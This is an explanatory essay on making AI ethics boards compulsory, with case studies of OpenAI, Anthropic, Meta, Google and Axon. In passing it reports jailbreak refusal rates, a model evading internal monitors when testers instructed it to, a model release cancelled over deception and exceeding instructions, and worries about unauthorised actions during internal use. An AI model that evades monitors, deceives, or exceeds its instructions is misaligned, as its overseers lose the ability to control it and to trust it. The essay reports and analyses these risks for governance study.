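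"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" is a guide for companies that set up boards voluntarily. A legislator who wanted to make boards compulsory would have to settle the same five questions as those companies, about a board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decisions and resources.

### The five design choices

A board could advise the directors on research priorities and investors, interpret the company's ethical principles, review releases and publications, assess its risk management, or give whistleblowers someone to talk to. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model or publish research one of the most important points to intervene. They warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board, so a board that made only quick checks could leave the company less careful than before.

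The choice of legal structure is mainly a trade-off between independence and information. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company works, but management can fire them or close the board. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, so it is harder to remove but slower to learn what the company is doing. It could also build expertise by working for several companies, though rivals would worry about their secrets.

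Existing boards have between 5 and 22 members. A company normally has to choose the first members, or appoint a committee to do so. If it also chooses their successors, it can gradually fill the board with people who agree with it. Members are better protected if the company can remove them only for misconduct. They also need time, because someone who works an hour or two a week can comment on a summary but can't examine a frontier model. However, few qualified people are available full-time.

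Voting rules can matter as much as membership. Suppose a board has nine members and five of them want to stop a release. The company can go ahead if blocking a release takes six votes, but not if approving one does. A board that can meet only when the company asks would also be useless in an emergency.

Even a binding decision by the board may be hard to enforce. If a company breaks a contract with its ethics board, a court will usually order compensation instead of making the company obey, and the board may have no financial loss to compensate. Courts will generally enforce rights written into the company's charter or attached to a special class of shares. A board without such rights can publish its objections or resign.

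A board that gets its money directly from the company each year has a reason to please it. Funding the board through a trust, several years in advance, would reduce this pressure. Management can also withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents, so the board needs other sources, such as internal auditors, outside evaluators and employees it trusts.

### One release, two kinds of board

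OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because the company published much of its evidence. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 1, 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released Astra two days after the announcement. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

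Suppose an ethics board had reviewed this evidence in August. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59 per cent

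OpenAI also had filters and account monitoring, which might have caught the attacker anyway. The board would therefore need to know how often all the safeguards failed together. It would also have to consider a finding in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. A cautious board might recommend giving the model only to vetted security teams for 60 days while outsiders attacked the full set of safeguards.

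An advisory board could not stop the chief executive from releasing a model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is also advisory. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. The directors may reverse that decision. An adviser who was ignored could appeal to the directors or resign, but resigning would leave one fewer critic to review the next model.

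A board with a veto could insist on the 60 days. Executives would probably consult it earlier, because a refusal just before launch would be expensive. But the board could do harm by keeping the model from people who would use it to repair software. Members might hesitate to use a veto that could only stop a release outright, so the power to attach conditions would probably be more useful. A veto over release would also leave the company free to use the model internally, where it could take unauthorised actions before any customer saw it.

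Both kinds of board depend on what employees tell them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, notes that OpenAI's directors rely on safety teams whose members the chief executive controls. He proposes protecting those members from dismissal, having the directors approve their appointments, and paying them from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. These measures would give the teams independence similar to that of the US Federal Reserve, though Caputo accepts that they would slow the company down. The problem came up again in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

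### What compulsion would add

A legal requirement would keep a company from dissolving its ethics board and would place the burden of having one on every developer, not just the careful ones. But a company could satisfy a law that required only "an ethics board" by appointing a few friendly professors who met twice a year. The requirement would help only if the law also specified how members were appointed, what they could see and what they could stop.

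Few proposals would require AI companies to have an ethics board, and those few lack detail. The main bills in Congress rely on outside evaluators instead. The White House accord includes an independent committee of directors, but companies signed it voluntarily. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are supposed to have a committee of directors or another independent body oversee systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is partly a public summary of the company's safety practices under that code. Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, but no company has to sign, and Meta refused.

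In 2023, China's science ministry and nine other bodies issued rules that require companies to set up an ethics review committee if their AI research touches ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the company. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of certain projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, which suggests that the government is concerned about political control as well as safety. The company chooses the committee, so the rules do little to guarantee its independence.

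Elsewhere, governments could use several legal routes:

- **Statute.** After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large American banks to have a risk committee of directors, including at least one experienced risk manager. A similar law could cover AI developers above a certain size. It would not guarantee competence, since Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it failed in 2023.
- **A condition of a licence or public money.** A licensing agency could refuse developers without a suitable board and penalise those that overrode one. Governments give frontier developers few research grants, but they could impose the same condition on companies that want public contracts.
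- **Settlement.** In 2019 Facebook settled privacy charges with the US Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion. It also had to create an independent privacy committee whose members Mark Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. This route reaches only companies already in legal trouble, and in 2023 the commission accused Facebook of breaking the order.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

The closest case in frontier AI came about through charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. To turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. They agreed in October 2025, with conditions.

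Many of the conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had announced would become an independent committee of directors. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the main terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
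- It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

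A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions. These conditions make the committee much stronger than the advisory board in the Astra example, especially because its authority covers development as well as release. However, the California agreement gives the attorney general notice of changes to the committee's authority but no explicit power to veto them. The nonprofit's control also lasts only while it keeps a special class of shares, which its own directors can give up.

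Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of critics that includes a former employee, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan. But at the time, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. The document defining the committee's powers was not public. The critics also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without their own full-time staff.

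They also identified a less obvious conflict. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, an average of about 17 per cent a year. This gives the people who can halt a release a financial reason, on the nonprofit's behalf, not to do so. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

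OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone. The public explanation came from OpenAI's head of safety systems, so the episode doesn't show that the committee forced the decision.

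The attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI had been a charity. They could not have demanded the same terms from Google or Meta, so applying those terms to every developer would require a new law.

### Lessons from research on people

Congress made ethical review compulsory at American universities and hospitals in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. An institutional review board (IRB) now generally has to approve federally funded research on people and clinical trials of new drugs before they start. Each board has at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The institution's officials cannot approve a study that its IRB has rejected, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding.

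IRBs can block research, but their judgements are inconsistent. Lee Green and colleagues sought approval for the same observational study at 43 clinics (*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, 2006). One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time. AI ethics boards would probably disagree even more, because they would have less experience and no settled way to measure the risks.

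Some boards are also careless. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a company and a study of a surgical gel. Two commercial IRBs rejected the study, but a third approved it. A real company could have taken its business to the third board, and private AI verifiers would have the same problem. In 2023 the GAO reported that the health department's oversight office carried out only three or four routine inspections a year of the country's roughly 2,300 IRBs. It also found that the government had not worked out how to measure whether IRBs protect people effectively.

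Institutional review boards (IRBs) would miss most of the danger from AI. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An IRB reviewing the laboratory trial in which novices worked with AI models would therefore have considered the novices' safety, but not whether the models were safe for the public.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues describe the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers who won grants from the university's AI institute could not receive the money until they had explained in writing their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then commented and could ask for changes.

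The panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small grants. It asked for further work on ten of the small-grant proposals, and all 41 projects eventually received funding. Every researcher who answered a survey was willing to go through the process again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. Only about 26 people answered, so the true share could plausibly be between 37 and 77 per cent. The survey measured researchers' opinions of the review, not whether it prevented harm.

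Stanford's panel had the advantage of seeing projects before researchers had spent the money. A board that first sees an AI model a week before launch has to argue against an investment of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Inside an AI company, the closest equivalent to a grant is computing power. If the company couldn't allocate chips to a large training run until its board had reviewed the plan, the board could ask for changes when they would still cost little.

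### The 2026 proposal and the objections to it

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026) is the most detailed recent plan. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Their paper proposes that frontier developers set up independent bodies to rule on specific decisions. Each body would have funding that the company could not take back. Its members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could not remove them without cause. They would publish their reasons, and the company would have to obey binding decisions and respond publicly to other recommendations.

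These protections match the weaknesses in OpenAI's arrangements quite well, particularly its unpublished rules and overlapping directors. But Yoshino and Lemos urge companies to adopt them rather than proposing a law to require them. They also have an obvious interest in presenting their own institution as a model. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, whereas Meta can usually restore a post that it removed by mistake. Yoshino and Lemos suggest that a board could judge companies by an external standard such as human rights law. That would help it assess surveillance or censorship, but not decide how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable.

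One objection to a binding board is that directors have legal duties to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, directors manage the company unless its charter provides otherwise. Shareholders might therefore sue directors who let outsiders cancel a product worth billions. OpenAI dealt with part of this problem by stating in the new company's charter that its mission takes priority. A statute would be simpler, because directors have no duty to break the law for profit.

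A board's slowness is harder to fix. The Oversight Board allows itself up to 90 days for an ordinary case. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on September 3, so a 90-day review of the older model would have ended after the newer one came out. A board that followed a model throughout its development could decide much faster, but its members would need to work close to full-time and might come to see themselves as part of the team.

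A diverse and independent board may still know too little about AI. Its members need to notice when a company's evidence is weak, but they don't need to run the tests themselves, any more than a judge needs to analyse DNA. The best remedy is probably to give them their own technical staff and direct access to embedded evaluators. Transluce's agreement to send its unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a good example of such access.

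Finally, a company could use its board's approval as a legal defence. After an accident, its lawyers could argue that it had acted reasonably because independent experts had agreed with it. Legislators could rule out this defence. Publishing the board's reasons would also weaken it, because victims could quote every warning the board had given, but the company's lawyers would then press members to put fewer of their doubts in writing.

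## How have company ethics boards performed so far?

Nearly all the public evidence on technology ethics boards comes from boards that companies set up voluntarily. Google's outside council never met. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive and then lost most of its members.

### Google and DeepMind

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The eight outside members were to meet four times that year and give advice on subjects such as facial recognition, but they had no power to make decisions. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company. Google dissolved the council on April 4. Nothing in the council's design prevented this, and closing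 it was easier for Google than a long fight with its own staff.

In January 2014, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), the contract gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) that DeepMind created. Because no such system existed, the board had little to do. Google never published its members' names. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a meeting at SpaceX that convinced Musk, a member, that the board was useless. He helped found OpenAI soon afterwards.

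The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. A council made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The founders had lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the company, because Google then owned DeepMind and paid its bills.

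### Axon's advisers

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but in 2019 Axon accepted its conclusion that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and agreed not to add it.

The board faced a harder test over a plan to put Tasers on drones. In 2022 it voted eight to four against even a limited trial with police. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. He had not consulted the board about using them there. Nine members resigned, and Smith paused the project as the news came out.

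The resignations seem to have worked where the vote had not, probably because they embarrassed the company in public. But board members can use this tactic only once, and Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

### OpenAI's board and its successor

OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much legal power as a board can have. It controlled the business, owed its first duty to OpenAI's mission and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

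After OpenAI's directors removed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman but could not run OpenAI without its staff. They had also given employees almost no explanation. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later told *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. This suggests the directors had been badly informed for at least a year before they dismissed him.

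*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. So the episode doesn't show how employees would react if directors blocked a particular model and published evidence that it was dangerous. Employees might be more sympathetic, but blocking a valuable model would also threaten their wealth, so directors would need to win them over quickly.

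The effects lasted well beyond that week. By October 2024 almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers had left, according to Caputo. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he stepped down from it that September. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general in 2025, the committee can halt a release. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board, and he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

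Outsiders still can't tell how willing the committee is to use its power. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. She also worried that directors who sit on both boards would be "dazzled by the potential for profits". A planned public share offering could add to the pressure. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their terms if its structure prevented a reasonable valuation.

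### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board has the longest record of decisions. Meta has to follow the board's rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts unless doing so would break the law. It also has to respond to the board's broader recommendations, but it doesn't have to adopt them. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. It put in $130 million in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022.

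In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board received almost 1.3 million appeals and decided 12 cases, overturning Meta in nine of them. In 2023 it decided more than 50 and overturned Meta in about 90 per cent, but many of these were short rulings in cases where Meta had already admitted its mistake. These rates don't measure how often Meta gets decisions wrong, because the board picks difficult and important cases. They do show that the board is willing to disagree with the company that pays for it.

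Meta has generally complied with its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. By the board's own count, Meta had also carried out or made progress on roughly three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations by late 2025. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

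The board can't control Meta's larger choices. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board could only complain that Meta had announced the changes "hastily". The board's good record on posts, which cost Meta almost nothing to restore, is therefore weak evidence for what would happen at a frontier developer, where cancelling a model could cost billions.

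### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its trust for decisions of that size. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that company directors normally answer only to shareholders, although AI could do great harm to people who own no shares. Anthropic therefore gave five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

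The trustees can't veto a model's release themselves. Anthropic states in its filing to sell shares to the public that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If they thought a planned release was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, who could outvote the other three and order the chief executive to wait. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them.

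This could work over several months, but might be too slow to stop a release planned for next week. The trustees would also need to hear about the release in time. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, they get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave release decisions to the board.

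The trustees' position weakened further in 2026. Jay Kreps, one of their four directors, resigned in May, and they had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors elected by the trustees and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties, so the trustees' directors could not have forced a decision that he and the other two shareholder-elected directors opposed. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, and leaving it empty for more than four months suggests that they saw no urgent need for one.

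### What the 2026 filing changed

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26. Its shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides control among five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
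| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | The seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't elect |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

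Only Class A and Class N shares carry a right to part of the company's profits. Before the sale, one class of investors elected its own director. Now the founders, through their single Class F share, normally choose the directors for all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

The founders' votes no longer depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company. This implies a total of about 17 billion shares, of which the founders together own about 10 per cent. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company but still 50.1 per cent of the vote.

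This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to put profit first, and the pledge gives the founders less reason to do so themselves. But it also prevents investors from removing the founders if they become reckless. The Class F share lasts until there have been fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could become the most powerful body at Anthropic once the founders have gone.

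Whether it lasts that long depends on who can change its powers. Under the original rules, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees could agree to changes with the shareholders or, in the early years, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental design, and required larger majorities as the trust gained power.

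According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the new structure. This should make it harder for outside investors to remove the trustees. But the founders run the company that the trustees are meant to check. If the trustees had Amodei dismissed, he and the other founders could appeal to the employees, as Altman effectively did in 2023. However, founders who wanted to abandon the mission would have to convince employees, many of whom joined Anthropic because of it. The employees' vote protects the trust only as long as they care more about the mission than about their leaders or the value of their shares.

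### Has the trust constrained Anthropic?

Anthropic describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The company wants the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and never expected them to intervene in ordinary business decisions. On this view, a lack of public conflict isn't evidence that the trust has failed, since good trustees would choose sensible directors and settle disagreements in private.

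Critics doubt that the trust has much power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, argues that the trust agreement could leave the trustees weak even if nobody intended it to. That agreement and a separate voting agreement were both still unpublished in early October 2026. The voting agreement, as loops points out, might limit whom the trustees can appoint. The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court over its promises, but Anthropic has made no comparable agreement with a public official.

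The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. The first five included Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. By October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have plenty of experience with governments and large institutions, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Such a body may be enough if the trustees get good technical advice, since their main job is to choose directors.

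The most revealing test so far was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The company's policy required the directors to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees presumably had a chance to object. They may have agreed that the old commitment no longer made sense, asked for the outside reviews in the new version, or objected and been overruled. The public record would look much the same in each case, so it doesn't show whether the trust had any influence.

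### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that would benefit it.

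More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts and the control of companies, and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Nate Soares, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, both signed. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what the company should do instead.

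The statement doesn't mention the trust, and its signatures are evidence of distrust rather than of what the trustees did. The charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges is partly right, but "quietly" is harder to defend because Anthropic announced the change publicly.

Anthropic has long answered the charge of racing by arguing that useful safety research requires frontier models, and that commercial success pays for them. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, claims significant progress towards the company's mission but adds that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Critics can accept the argument about research and still object that it would justify almost any release. An independent board would be useful because it could decide when the argument no longer held. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes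 clear in its filing that it won't slow down alone, and presents self-improving AI as necessary to keep up with its rivals. Trustees who wanted a pause would therefore have to overturn the business plan that investors had just spent $81 billion on.

### Why some boards changed decisions

Legal power alone doesn't explain the results. OpenAI's directors had far more of it than Axon's advisers, yet Altman returned within a week of being fired, while Axon followed its advisers and kept facial recognition off its cameras for years. Legal power worked best at Meta, where the board also had protected funding and ruled on decisions that cost the company little. A compulsory AI board would need similar protection to make decisions that cost developers much more.

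A secure budget for the board solves only part of the money problem. The large sums that employees and investors had at stake defeated the OpenAI directors, not the directors' own pay. Employees and investors would also have large sums at stake at Anthropic, where a 10 per cent fall in the share price after a clash would wipe out $150 billion. The directors would have to make their case to employees while the price was falling.

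A board needs information early enough to act on it. OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT too late to review it, and Axon's advisers had no chance to consider drones in schools before Smith announced them. Even Meta's board depends on the company's cooperation. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Meta 46 questions, and Meta declined to answer seven. A law could help by giving boards a right to documents and requiring executives to notify them before training or releasing a model.

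Staff loyalty is harder to secure by law. Employees brought down Google's council and got Altman reinstated at OpenAI, and no law could make engineers stay at a company whose board had angered them. But compulsory boards might weaken the threat to leave. OpenAI's employees could threaten to go to Microsoft partly because no similar board would have controlled their work there. If every large developer had a board with the same powers, moving to a rival would not free them from outside control unless the rival was abroad.

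These explanations rest on only a few cases, in which several things often went wrong at once. The companies also chose to have boards, so their experience may not predict how a company would treat a board it didn't want. And failures attract more attention than successes. GeekWire reported that Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, said in 2018 that the company had given up "significant sales" on the advice of Aether, its internal AI ethics committee. Microsoft didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't check how much business it had turned away or whether the committee's advice was the reason. A law that made boards compulsory could also require them to publish how often they objected to a project and what the company did next.
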